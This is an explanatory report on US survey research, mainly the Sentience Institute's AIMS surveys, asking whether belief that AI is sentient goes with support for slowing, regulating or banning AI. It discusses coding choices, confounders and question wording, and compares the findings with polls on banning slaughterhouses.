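# Does believing AI is sentient go with wanting AI restricted? What surveys show

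## The question and the surveys that bear on it

Some people tell pollsters that existing artificial intelligence (AI) systems are sentient, meaning that the systems can have good and bad experiences, such as happiness and suffering. Majorities in the United States want AI slowed, regulated or, in some of its possible forms, banned. This report asks whether people who believe AI is sentient are more or less likely to want it restricted. If they are, a harder question is whether coming to see AI as sentient changes what a person wants done about it.

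Most of the figures behind this question come from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey (AIMS), which the Sentience Institute, a nonprofit think tank, has run since 2021. Pauketat, Ladak, Manoli and Anthis (2024) reported that in 2023 about one in five US adults said some AI was already sentient, and well over half backed a global ban on developing sentient AI. These two figures alone don't show whether people support a ban because they think machines have begun to feel.

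The totals don't support that story or any other about how the two views are related. Suppose that, of 100 people, 20 think some AI is sentient and 60 want the ban. If all 20 believers back the ban, so do 40 of the other 80, or half. If none of the 20 back it, then 60 of the other 80 do, or three in four. Both cases fit the totals, so to choose between them we need each person's answers to both questions.

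AIMS asks the same respondents about both AI sentience and AI policy, so it is more useful here than the many polls that cover only policy. Support for slowing AI has lasted. In October 2026, 64% of US adults told AP-NORC pollsters that AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). But that figure doesn't show what those adults think an AI is.

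### Sentience, intelligence and autonomy

The AIMS researchers tell respondents that sentience is "the capacity to have positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering." Sentience in this sense differs from intelligence and autonomy. Intelligence is skill at solving problems, and a chess program can beat every human player without feeling anything good or bad. Autonomy is the ability to act without somebody directing each step. A robot vacuum cleaner has a little autonomy, but few people worry about whether it is happy or suffering.

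People may not keep these ideas apart when they answer a survey. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy*, ran four experiments in which 2,702 participants read about an AI that was autonomous, sentient, both or neither. The preprint, *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025), gives the wording. Participants in one "no sentience" group read that an AI called Corion had no moods or emotions, and that it felt nothing when a breeze cooled the room. Calling the AI sentient also made participants think it more autonomous, and this spillover was stronger than the one from autonomy to sentience. So a person who tells a pollster that AI is sentient is probably assuming something about what it can do on its own as well. (The experimenters also counted sensory perception and information processing as part of sentience. The AIMS definition mentions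 neither.)

The other term AIMS respondents see, "robots/AIs", is broad. It covers robots, problem-solving computer programs and virtual copies of human brains, with or without bodies, existing now or in the future. Two respondents can agree that some "robots/AIs" are sentient while one pictures a chatbot and the other a humanoid robot.

### How AIMS works

| Wave | Fieldwork | Respondents | Effective sample after weighting |
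|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | November–December 2021 | 1,232 | 942 |
| 2023 main survey | April–May 2023 | 1,169 | 1,109 |
| 2023 supplement | May–July 2023 | 1,099 | 1,082 |
| 2024, usual panels | November–December 2024 | 1,099 | 1,023 |
| 2024, Prolific | November–December 2024 | 1,510 | 1,269 |

Each wave has a new sample, and the researchers exclude people who took part before. Pauketat and her co-authors call the study longitudinal, which is true of the public as a whole but not of individuals. AIMS therefore can't show whether a person who comes to believe in AI sentience then changes their view of a ban.

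Respondents come from online panels of people who have signed up to answer surveys. Ipsos, Dynata, Disqo and other firms run the panels. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022) describes the method. The panel company fills quotas for age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income. The researchers then correct any remaining imbalance by "raking", which means adjusting how much each respondent counts until the sample matches the census on one trait, then on the next, and repeating the cycle until all the traits match at once. Raking reduces precision somewhat, because a few people end up representing many. The effective sample size in the table reflects this loss. The 2021 wave of 1,232 people is about as precise as an unweighted sample of 942.

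The 2023 main survey, *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023), changed only the codes that respondents typed for "never" and "already happened" in two questions about dates. The supplement that followed, *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023), used a different questionnaire. It put risk and safety near the front, added policies such as a ban on AI smarter than humans, and asked about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It also dropped the word "sentient" from many statements about how people should treat AI. The supplement therefore has the most material on restriction, but readers can't always compare its results with those of the main survey.

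A sample that matches the census may still not represent the public. In 2024 the researchers gave the same questionnaire to their usual panels and to a "Representative Sample" from Prolific, a recruitment platform popular with academics. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that the two samples differed significantly on 82% of the items, even after weighting. On Prolific, 64% of respondents had had a conversation with a robot or AI, compared with 29% on the usual panels. The usual panels are the better guide because they match the census on more traits, but their members also volunteer for online surveys.

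Belief that sentient AI exists and support for banning its development were both higher on the usual panels (17% and 66%) than on Prolific (11% and 57%). This does not show that believers are more likely to support a ban. The two groups differ in schooling, politics, religion and experience of AI, and within either group, believers could oppose the ban more than non-believers do.

The newest published AIMS figures date from those last weeks of 2024. Pauketat (2026), in *2025 End of Year Summary*, mentioned another wave and another supplement in 2025, but as of early December 2026 the institute does not appear to have published results from either. Nearly half of the usual-panel respondents in 2024 reported none of the experiences with AI that the survey listed, and far more people have surely talked to a chatbot since. The percentages have probably changed, but we don't know whether the link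 between the answers has changed too.

The Sentience Institute is not neutral on AI welfare, and it has reason to hope that the public cares about it. Its *Our Perspective* sets out the goal of a society that brings all sentient beings, including digital ones, into the innermost part of its "moral circle", the philosophers' term for the set of beings whose interests people take into account. The team preregistered each wave, meaning it filed its plans publicly beforehand. In 2021 it also filed numerical predictions of the answers, and the public showed more moral concern for sentient AI than the researchers had expected. Preregistration makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards, but it can't correct a slanted question. It also didn't cover everything; the supplement's regressions on demographic traits, for instance, were unplanned.

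Some features of the questionnaire are a stronger reason for caution than the institute's motives. In the main survey, respondents were asked whether any existing AI is sentient only after more than a dozen statements about sentient robots and AIs, including the proposed ban. Pauketat and colleagues concede in the 2021 report that the survey "likely implied" that artificial sentience was possible. They also raise acquiescence bias, some people's tendency to agree with whatever statement they see.

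The percentages are also calculated on different bases. The share who call some AI sentient is out of all respondents, including those who are not sure. The share who back a ban leaves out everyone who chose "No opinion", on average about 15% of respondents for the ban questions in 2021, so support among all adults is lower than the headline figure. For averages and correlations, the researchers instead score "No opinion" as 4, the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 7. This keeps everyone in the analysis, but it treats a person who has never thought about the matter the same as someone who firmly holds a moderate view.

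Pauketat, Ladak and colleagues have posted the individual responses to their *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* for anyone to reanalyse. Several papers already use them. *World-making for a future with sentient AI* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2025) analyses what people expect of a future with sentient AI, and *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock and colleagues, 2025) relates support for regulation to trust and perceived risk. Because these papers share a survey, agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams with separate samples.

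### Correlation, adjustment and cause

A correlation, written r, measures how closely two things rise and fall together. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no straight-line relationship. As an invented example, suppose 100 people see a lot of mind in AI, 100 see little, and exactly half of the 200 back a ban.

| Correlation | Ban supporters among the 100 who see a lot of mind | Ban supporters among the 100 who see little |
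|---|---|---|
| r = 0 | 50 | 50 |
| r = 0.1 | 55 | 45 |
| r = 0.5 | 75 | 25 |
| r = −0.1 | 45 | 55 |

A person's view of AI minds predicts their view of the ban fairly well at r = 0.5, but barely better than chance at r = 0.1. The square of r gives the share of the variation in one answer that a linear relationship with the other can account for, which is 25% at r = 0.5 and 1% at r = 0.1.

The traditional labels for correlations of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 are small, medium and large. In the 2023 supplement, Pauketat and colleagues also cite lower benchmarks of 0.04, 0.16 and 0.41, which come from the effects psychologists find in preregistered studies. With about 1,100 respondents, a correlation of roughly 0.06 is statistically significant by the usual standard, so a significant link can still be far too weak to predict what anybody thinks. Two beliefs can also be related even when the correlation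 between them is near zero. This could happen if firm believers and firm deniers both favoured a ban and the undecided did not.

The link could be real without either view causing the other. Among the same 200 people, 80 of the 100 who see a lot of mind in AI might be young, compared with 20 of the 100 who see little. If 40% of the young and 70% of the old back the ban, whatever they think about AI minds, then 46 of those who see a lot of mind back it (32 young, 14 old), compared with 64 of those who see little (8 young, 56 old). The correlation is about −0.18, and age produces all of it. Age is a confounder here, meaning a third trait that influences both the belief and the policy view.

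Regression adjustment is the standard remedy. The analyst fits an equation such as

support for the ban = a + b × mind perception + c × age

and reads off b, the difference in support that goes with an extra point of mind perception among people of the same age. In the invented example b is zero. The method can only deal with traits that somebody measured, and the 2024 comparison shows how far short that may fall. Pauketat and colleagues tried to explain why the usual panels scored higher than Prolific on an average of three ban questions. Demographic traits, politics and experience of AI together accounted for 7.6% of the gap.

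Adjusting for more traits does not always improve the estimate, either. Perhaps people who come to see AI as sentient start to find it threatening, and want a ban for that reason. Perceived threat would then be a mediator, a step on the path from the belief to the policy view. An analyst who adjusts for it removes part of the effect being measured and may report that the belief makes no difference. The calculation is the same for a mediator and a confounder, so the analyst has to argue for whether the trait or the belief came first, which can be hard to settle. For example, using AI every day might lead people to see a mind in it and, separately, to dislike bans, but seeing a mind in it might also keep them using it.

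People's views on AI policy may influence whether they believe AI is sentient. In the supplement, Pauketat and colleagues suggest that caution and a sense of threat might stop people from seeing minds in language models, but that seeing minds in them could equally affect how cautious or threatened people feel. They call for experiments to find out.

Acquiescence is a confounder that pushes the correlation upwards, because a respondent who says yes to everything will say both that AI is sentient and that governments should ban it. A negative correlation in AIMS would have appeared despite this bias, so it would be slightly stronger evidence than a positive one of the same size.

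### The possible answers

People who believe AI is sentient might be more likely to want it restricted, either because they don't want anyone to build more machines that can suffer or because they find a feeling machine frightening. They might instead be less likely to want restrictions, if seeing a mind in AI makes people warm to it, or if AI enthusiasts are both more willing to see a mind in it and more opposed to bans. In the 2023 supplement, people who saw more mind in language models were slightly less supportive of bans. There could also be little or no link, which would be unsurprising if most people have never had reason to connect the two subjects.

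The answer could also depend on which belief and which policy one picks. A ban on sentient AI makes most sense to someone who thinks sentient AI is at least possible, but a person can want fewer data centres without any opinion about sentience. Someone can also think that AI could one day suffer without thinking that ChatGPT suffers now. If some links between beliefs and policies are positive and others negative, an average over several of them could be close to zero and hide the individual links.

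## What counts as believing that AI is sentient

In AIMS, Pauketat and colleagues ask about current and possible sentience separately, and the 2023 supplement added a question about ChatGPT.

| Belief | Wording | 2023 | 2024, usual panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current sentience | "Do you think any robots/AIs that currently exist ... are sentient?" | 18.8% yes, 42.2% no, 39.0% not sure | 17% yes, 45% no, 38% not sure |
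| Sentience of ChatGPT | "Do you think ChatGPT is sentient?" | about 10% yes | – |
| Possible sentience | "Do you think it could ever be possible for robots/AIs to be sentient?" | 38.2% yes | 35% yes, 25% no, 40% not sure |

Anyone who thinks ChatGPT is sentient should also say that some existing AI is sentient, and anyone who says that should agree that sentient AI is possible, but the reverse doesn't hold. The term "robots/AIs" is so broad that a respondent can say yes to the question about existing AI without having a particular product in mind. That is probably one reason about twice as many people said yes to that question as to the one about ChatGPT, though the ChatGPT figure also comes from a different sample.

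Answers also differ between present and future AI. In 2024, 45% said that no existing AI is sentient, but only 25% said that AI never could be. At least 20% of respondents therefore denied that AI is sentient now without ruling out that it could be in the future.

Which sample is more open to AI sentience can depend on which of the two beliefs is measured. Respondents on Prolific were less likely than those on the usual panels to say that sentient AI exists, but more likely to say that it is possible (41% against 35%).

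AIMS respondents also guess how many years it will take for robots and AIs to become sentient. Across this and similar questions about other milestones, such as superintelligence, the typical guess is two to five years, even though 65% of respondents in 2024 either thought sentient AI impossible or weren't sure. The question begins "If you had to guess", which pushes people with no firm view to name a number. For the date questions in the supplement, which covered general, human-level and superhuman AI, Pauketat and colleagues also left out everyone who answered "never" before they took the median. Those medians therefore show only when people who expect these kinds of AI think they will arrive.

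### Degrees of mind

Respondents also rate how far AI has particular capacities, on a scale up to 100. The main survey's mind perception score is the average of four ratings: experiencing emotions, having feelings, thinking analytically and being rational. (The supplement's 14-item version, for language models, adds capacities as different as friendliness and seeking power.)

In 2023, respondents gave AI an average of 36.5 out of 100 for having feelings, which is close to the meaning of sentience in the survey. Yet only 19% said that any AI was sentient. Even if all of them had given AI 100 for feelings, the other 81% would have had to average about 22 to produce the overall figure. Many people who didn't call any AI sentient therefore still credited it with some feeling.

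A rating of 20 could mean that AI feels a little, or that there is a 20% chance that it feels anything. It could also come from a respondent who avoids the ends of scales. The average rating doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It also doesn't show whether most people answered around 35, or a third answered 100 and the rest answered close to zero.

AIMS also measures two broader attitudes. One is a general tendency to anthropomorphise, or see human qualities in things that aren't human. Someone who calls a car stubborn is anthropomorphising, but probably doesn't think the car has good and bad experiences. This tendency is better understood as a trait of the respondent than as an opinion about AI. It may raise a person's ratings of every machine, so analysts studying belief in AI sentience might want to adjust for it, but shouldn't use it as a substitute for that belief.

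The other is the belief that artificial beings have spirits. A person can believe that a robot has a spirit, as a river or a shrine might, without thinking that it ever feels happy, while someone who thinks the right kind of computation produces suffering can believe in sentient AI but not in spirits. Many people may well hold both beliefs, but a link between belief in spirits and support for a ban could have more to do with religion than with sentience.

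### The people who are not sure

In 2023, about twice as many respondents were unsure whether any existing AI is sentient as said "yes". Some had presumably never considered the question, while others may have thought about it at length and concluded that nobody knows. An analyst relating belief in current sentience to support for a ban has to decide how to classify these respondents, and that choice can determine the result.

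In an invented example, 100 people split roughly as the public does, with 20 saying AI is sentient, 40 saying it isn't and 40 not sure. Of the 20 who say it is, 12 back a ban, as do 24 of the 40 who say it isn't, so support is 60% in both groups. Among the 40 who are unsure, 32 back it, or 80%.

| What the analyst does with "not sure" | Support for the ban | Correlation between belief and support |
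|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | Believers 60%, deniers 60% | 0 |
| Counts them as "no" | Believers 60%, everyone else 70% | −0.09 |
| Counts them as "yes" | Believers and unsure 73%, deniers 60% | 0.14 |
| Places them halfway between "no" and "yes" | Deniers 60%, unsure 80%, believers 60% | 0.05 |

The answers of the same 100 people can show a negative link, a positive link or none, depending on what counts as believing that AI is sentient. In a sample the size of AIMS, both −0.09 and 0.14 would be statistically significant, so two teams could publish opposite findings from the same answers without either making an arithmetic mistake.

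Counting unsure respondents as "no" makes sense for comparing people who believe AI is sentient with everyone else. If the aim is to identify people who take the possibility seriously, it makes sense to count the unsure as "yes", because someone might want a ban as a precaution without being convinced. It would be misleading, though, to call the combined group "believers".

Excluding unsure respondents discards nearly 40% of the sample and changes who the remaining people represent. In the 2023 data, it raises the share of believers from 18.8% to about 31%. In 2024, it would remove a larger share of the usual panels, where 38% were unsure, than of the Prolific sample, where 25% were.

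Coding "not sure" as halfway between "no" and "yes" treats being unsure as half a belief, but people can be unsure and still think sentience very unlikely. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025), the median US adult put the probability that AI had subjective experience in 2024 at 5%. Halfway coding is also a poor fit for the pattern in the example, where support rises from "no" to "not sure" and then falls for "yes". It is safest to report support for the ban in each of the three groups before calculating a single correlation.

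### Why the polls disagree

Published figures for the share of people who see today's AI as conscious or sentient range from about 5% to 67%. Most of that variation is probably because researchers counted different things.

The 67% is from a study that Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming published in 2024, using answers they had collected in mid-2023. Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* reported that 300 people in the US took part. Participants rated ChatGPT from 1 (clearly does not have conscious experiences) to 100 (clearly does), and the 67% are those who chose any number above 1. This includes anyone who chose 2, the second-lowest rating. The University of Waterloo's press release about the study, *Is AI conscious?*, has the words "Most people say yes" in its headline, although participants gave ratings rather than yes-or-no answers.

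A later experiment better shows how strong these beliefs are. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) used the same scale with 410 US adults on Prolific in July and August 2024. This time 57% gave ChatGPT a rating above 1, but the median rating was 6 and the mean was 21.5.

A few months later, 11% of the AIMS respondents on Prolific said that some existing AI was sentient. Both samples were American adults from the same platform in the same year, so differences between the respondents probably don't explain much of the gap between 57% and 11%. The AIMS question also covered all existing robots and AIs, which should have made people more likely to say yes. The obvious explanation is the scoring, since the 57% includes everyone who didn't completely rule out consciousness, while the 11% includes only people who affirmed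 sentience. The wording could also explain some of the gap, because sentience in AIMS requires good and bad experiences, and a person might think ChatGPT has some dim awareness that is neither.

The fall from 67% to 57% may simply reflect differences between the two samples, so it is not good evidence that belief was declining. The second experiment also added a task in which participants received advice, supposedly from ChatGPT, but if this had any effect, it seems to have raised the ratings. Participants who did the task first rated ChatGPT's consciousness at 24 on average, compared with 19 for those who gave their ratings first, although Colombatto and colleagues found the statistical evidence for a difference inconclusive.

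The summary of a survey result can differ considerably from the question people answered, as international figures from 2025 show. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) gathers public views on AI through regular online discussions with people in about 70 countries. Its research director, Agnew, reported that 36.3% of 1,023 participants had experienced moments when AI seemed conscious or understanding. CIP's *How the World Lives with AI* gives the same percentage for people who had felt that an AI "truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious", but its introduction states that one in three people believe their AI might be conscious. CIP's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* states that one in three believe their AI showed consciousness at some point.

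These are three different claims, and a yes to the question supports only the weakest. Someone who felt understood by a chatbot could truthfully say yes without thinking it was conscious. When CIP asked what had given people the impression, 45 participants endorsed the answer that the AI had given the feedback they expected. Another answer was that it had selected the tasks they needed. Neither has much to do with whether the AI can feel. The impression can also pass, as it does when a shop mannequin briefly looks like a person.

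The same discussions suggest that American results may not hold in other regions. Agnew describes participants in Arabic-speaking regions as rejecting AI consciousness outright, while those in southern Europe were open to it. People who had entertained the idea tended to cite a personal experience, while those who never had tended to reject it on principle. Learning and adapting over time would be at least somewhat convincing evidence of consciousness to 54.3% of participants, compared with only 36.5% for statements of empathy.

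Polls with more similar questions still produce different results. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues, 2024) compares the 19% of AIMS respondents who said in 2023 that some AI was already sentient with 5% in a poll that year by the research firm Public First. The polls it compares came from the US and the UK, so nationality may explain part of the difference. The AIMS questionnaire probably contributed too, since sentient AI comes up repeatedly before the question about whether any exists.

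Fernandez and colleagues also cite a 2023 poll by the Verge, a technology news site, in which about half of more than 2,000 US adults expected a sentient AI to emerge at some point. In AIMS that year, only 38.2% said sentient AI was possible. Taken literally, these results mean that more Americans expected sentient AI than thought it possible. The mismatch probably arises because more than a third of AIMS respondents chose "not sure", and some of them would lean towards "yes" if asked what they expect.

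Opinion about whether AI will become conscious seems to be widely spread. YouGov (2025), in *How likely do you think it is that some artificial intelligence (AI)*, asked 3,516 US adults how likely it is that some AI systems will eventually develop consciousness, and none of the six response categories drew more than 28%. This question is closer to the AIMS item on possible sentience than to the one on current sentience, but it asks about likelihood, and a person can think conscious AI is possible while doubting that anyone will build it.

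### People who are hard to classify

Someone who is certain that AI thinks but feels nothing does not believe in AI sentience on the AIMS definition. On the four capacities in the main survey, though, this person would give AI 100 for thinking analytically, 100 for being rational, and zero for both emotions and feelings. Their mind perception score would be the average of these, 50, which is above the 2024 average of 45.6 on the usual panels. An analyst who treated the score as a measure of belief in sentience would wrongly count them as more inclined than average to believe that AI is sentient.

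A milder version of this view is common. In an experiment by Colombatto and colleagues, participants gave ChatGPT an average of 59 for abilities such as reasoning and memory, and 12 for states such as happiness and fear. They also had to say which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, and could change their answer after seeing what they believed was ChatGPT's choice (it was really an earlier participant's). Those who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent were much more willing to take its advice, while those who rated it higher on feelings were slightly less willing. A single score that averaged the two kinds of rating would have hidden this difference. It could also hide differences in views on policy, if people who think AI is clever and people who think it has feelings want different policies.

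A person can also think that a robot can be conscious without being able to suffer. Fernandez and colleagues describe research from 2010 in which ordinary people were more willing than philosophers to say that a robot could see red, but denied that it felt pain. Someone with this view can answer yes to a survey about consciousness and no to AIMS without contradiction.

Politeness is weaker evidence of belief than any of the survey answers. A person who types "please" to a chatbot may be following a habit, and may never have wondered whether the chatbot can appreciate it. People can also talk about an AI as if it has a mind without believing that it does. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review which found that users consistently ascribe beliefs, intentions and goals to artificial systems that they acknowledge have none. They do so most reliably when the system produces language and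 responds to what they say, as every chatbot does.

*Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) asks whether people who call a chatbot conscious genuinely believe it, and classifies the attitudes that could lie behind the statement. The same doubt applies to survey answers. AIMS asks a direct question and includes a definition, which gives a user who is polite to chatbots a fair chance to say no. CIP asks about moments when AI seemed understanding or conscious, and might well count the same person among the one in three. Neither question measures how firmly people hold a view or whether they would act on it.

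Someone who is sure that AI isn't sentient yet, but expects it to be within five years, would answer "no" on current sentience and "yes" on possible sentience. An analysis that uses only the first answer groups them with people who think a sentient machine is impossible, even though people who think that wouldn't expect a ban on developing sentient AI to prevent anything, and this person would.

An analyst has to combine the answers to both questions to identify people who think sentient AI is possible but don't say it already exists. This group may be large. In 2024, 17% of respondents said that sentient AI exists. If all of them also said that it is possible, then another 18% of respondents thought it possible without saying that it exists.

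## What counts as supporting restrictions on AI

People who want AI restricted may want companies to develop it more slowly, meet safety standards, or never build certain kinds of AI. Someone can support one of these policies without supporting the others. For example, a person could welcome rapid progress in medical AI but want a worldwide ban on machines that can suffer.

The 2023 AIMS surveys covered several of these policies. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports what share of respondents with an opinion supported each one.

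| Policy | Statement in AIMS | 2023 main survey | 2023 supplement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to slow AI | "I support public campaigns to slow down AI development" | – | 71.3% |
| Slowing AI by regulation | "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" | – | 71.0% |
| Banning smarter-than-human AI | "I support banning the development of artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans" | – | 62.9% |
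| Banning data centres large enough to train such AI | Support for a global ban | – | 64.4% |
| Banning sentient AI | "I support a global ban on the development of sentience in robots/AIs" | 61.5% | 69.5% |
| Banning AI-enhanced humans | Support for a global ban | 65.8% | 71.1% |
| Banning robot-human hybrids | Support for a global ban | 67.8% | 72.3% |

The statement about regulation mentions only regulation that slows AI down, but a government could also regulate AI for safety without meaning to delay it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in September 2026, 86% of US adults supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it.

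### Soft and strong regulation

In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock and colleagues divide regulation into "stronger" and "softer". Stronger regulation means immediate bans or broad prohibitions, such as the European Union's ban on manipulative AI. They measured support for it by averaging support for bans on smarter-than-human AI, large data centres and sentient AI. Softer regulation means government programmes that limit some uses of AI, or slow its development, without direct enforcement. They measured support for it by averaging answers to the statements about campaigns and regulation that slow AI, along with a reversed version of the regulation statement.

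The labels don't fit the statements perfectly. A respondent who wants regulation that slows AI may be picturing a law with heavy fines, which wouldn't be soft by this definition. A public campaign isn't regulation, though it may lead to some.

Average support was almost the same for softer regulation (slowing AI) and stronger regulation (bans), at 4.79 and 4.71 on a scale from 1 to 7. The correlation between the two was 0.64, so people who favoured one tended to favour the other, but their linear relationship accounts for only about 41% of the variation in either. Lower support for bans among people who believe AI is sentient would not necessarily mean lower support for slowing AI.

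Support for the milder and harsher policies may be so similar because AIMS respondents judged each statement separately, and someone worried about AI could agree with all of them. Quinnipiac instead gave people four options for what US companies should do. 30% chose stopping the development of powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose slowing it down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, also reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. These questions differ from the AIMS ones in date and content, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. Still, the results suggest that some people who agree with a ban would choose a milder policy if a poll offered one.

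### How many people support a ban on sentient AI

Support for banning sentient AI has risen with each main AIMS survey. The last column below shows estimated support among all respondents if about 15% had no opinion in each survey, as in 2021.

| Survey | Support among those with an opinion | Approximate support among all respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 57.7% | 49% |
| 2023 main survey | 61.5% | 52% |
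| 2023 supplement | 69.5% | 59% |
| 2024, usual panels | 66% | 56% |

By this estimate, support for the ban was just under half in 2021 and a modest majority in 2024. The 2021 result was still much higher than forecasters expected, as their median prediction was 24.4%.

The increase between 2021 and the 2023 main survey is weak evidence of a change in opinion. Anthis and colleagues tested many changes at once, which produces some false alarms, so they applied a stricter test, and the increase narrowly failed it. The rise of about eight points from 2021 to 2024 is harder to attribute to chance, because sampling error alone would rarely produce so large a difference in surveys of this size.

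The 2023 supplement shouldn't be used to measure change since 2021. In their abstract, Anthis and colleagues write that people became more opposed to building digital minds, and they report 69% support for banning sentient AI in 2023. That figure comes from the supplement and is almost 12 points higher than the 2021 figure, but support rose by less than four points in the survey that kept the same questionnaire. All three bans that appeared in both 2023 surveys had more support in the supplement, by between 4.5 and 8 points. The supplement's early questions about risk may have made people more cautious. Anthis and colleagues also mention its later fieldwork and random variation as possible explanations.

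### Supporting a ban without believing AI is sentient

A ban on developing sentient AI concerns what people may build in the future. Someone who is certain that no existing AI feels anything can still support it, just as people can support a ban on human cloning before anyone has been cloned.

Fernandez and colleagues, for example, judge in their paper on AI consciousness that current AI systems are probably not conscious, yet they recommend that nobody intentionally build conscious AI, at least until its risks and benefits are clearer. The AIMS statement has a similar origin. According to Bullock and colleagues, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's 2021 proposal for a moratorium on "synthetic phenomenology", or artificial conscious experience, helped inspire the policy questions.

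Most members of the public who support the ban don't say that sentient AI exists either. In 2024, about 56% of all respondents on the usual panels supported the ban, by the estimate above, and 17% said that some existing AI was sentient. Even if that entire 17% supported the ban, they would make up only about three in ten of its supporters.

Only 35% of respondents said sentient AI was possible, so at least 21% of all respondents supported the ban while doubting or denying that possibility. Most of them were probably unsure, since 40% of the sample chose "not sure" and a ban makes sense as a precaution. But some may have supported it because they dislike AI or because "sentience" sounded sinister. Support for the ban is therefore poor evidence that a person believes AI is or will be sentient.

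A person can also support some bans to protect AI itself. In the 2023 main survey, 56.0% of those with an opinion backed a global ban on developing applications that put the welfare of robots or AIs at risk. The ban index doesn't include this item.

### What the ban index measures

The ban index averages support for global bans on sentient AI, AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids. Only the ban on sentient AI concerns whether machines can feel. The other two are about altering humans, and AIMS doesn't define either term, so one respondent might picture a soldier with a brain implant while another pictures an amputee with an advanced artificial arm. A person could support both of these bans on religious grounds without having any view about chatbots.

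Suppose one respondent strongly agrees with banning enhanced humans and hybrids (7 on each) but disagrees with banning sentient AI (2), for an index score of 5.3. Another strongly agrees with banning sentient AI (7) but disagrees with the other two bans (2 on each), and scores 3.7. The first respondent therefore counts as more cautious than the second, despite opposing the ban on sentient AI.

Averaging several answers reduces the influence of a careless response to any one of them, but for a question about sentience, it would be better to analyse the ban on sentient AI separately as well. The index and the measure of stronger regulation that Bullock and colleagues use each consist of three bans, but they share only the ban on sentient AI, so a trait that predicts one measure may not predict the other.

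In 2024, Pauketat and colleagues recorded an average index score of 4.82 on the usual panels, on a scale where 4 means no opinion and 5 means "somewhat agree". People who oppose the bans lower this average, so supporters may agree more strongly than "somewhat".

The ban on sentient AI also averaged 4.82 in the 2023 supplement, and the percentages for that item can be used to estimate how strongly its supporters felt. Suppose that out of 100 respondents, 15 had no opinion, 59 agreed and 26 disagreed. Their scores must add up to 482. The 15 with no opinion score 4 each, for a total of 60. The 26 opponents add at most 78, if they all chose the mildest form of disagreement, which scores 3. That leaves at least 344 for the 59 supporters, an average of at least 5.8 each, which is close to the score of 6 for a plain "agree".

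### How firm is this support?

The supplement included a modest test of whether people's support for restrictions changes when they hear the other side, using a YouGov question about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. The original version said that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause, citing "profound risks to society and humanity". Pauketat and colleagues added a version saying that critics of the pause expected AI research to bring enormous social and economic benefits. Support was 69.1% with the argument for the pause and 65.9% with the argument against it. These percentages count people who weren't sure in the total, so they are firmer majorities than the same percentages would be for the bans.

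A difference of about three points suggests that support for a pause didn't depend on hearing only one side. But this was a weak test, because the critics' argument was abstract and didn't include what respondents might personally lose from a pause. The same survey also contained both versions, so some people may have repeated an earlier answer to be consistent.

The supplement also allows a rough check on acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. Respondents rated both "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" and the same statement with "oppose" in place of "support". On a scale from 1 to 7, a perfectly consistent person's two answers add up to 8. The averages were 4.90 and 3.40, which add up to 8.30, so respondents were slightly too willing to agree. Splitting the excess equally between the two statements reduces average support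 for regulation from 4.90 to 4.75, which is still well above the midpoint of 4. The statement about banning sentient AI had no reversed version, so it can't be checked this way.

### The dispute over banning slaughterhouses

An earlier Sentience Institute survey gives more reason for doubt. In 2017, 47% of US adults with an opinion, or about 43% of all respondents, supported a ban on slaughterhouses. Yet only around 1% of Americans appear to be vegetarian, and 97% of respondents agreed that whether to eat animals is a personal choice. Neil Dullaghan examined this conflict in *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming* (Rethink Priorities, 2022).

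Researchers at Oklahoma State University had already repeated the question and found similar support. They then asked supporters whether they had known that livestock are killed in slaughterhouses and that they couldn't eat meat without slaughterhouses. More than a quarter said they hadn't, and removing these people left 34% in favour. According to Illinois Extension (2018), the researchers thought even 34% was too high, because earlier statements about discomfort with the food industry could make people seem less fond of meat than they are. They added that most surveys, including their own, have biases of this kind.

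Dullaghan tried a different question. Participants read that some members of Congress wanted to make slaughterhouses illegal, then read one argument for the ban (killing animals is wrong) and one against it (people have a right to eat meat, and farmers can treat animals humanely without a ban). Some participants also had to explain their answer.

| Question about banning slaughterhouses | Participants | Support |
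|---|---|---|
| Arguments for and against | 350 | 20.4% |
| Arguments for and against, with a request for reasons | 350 | 7.9% |
| Arguments for and against, with a request for reasons, in a later survey | 2,698 | 15.7% |

The figures from the two smaller groups are imprecise. The 20.4%, for example, has a 95% confidence interval from 11% to about 35%. The later survey is more reliable, and 67.7% of its participants opposed the ban. All of them came from Prolific, where support for restrictions may be lower than on other panels, but that is unlikely to explain such a large fall.

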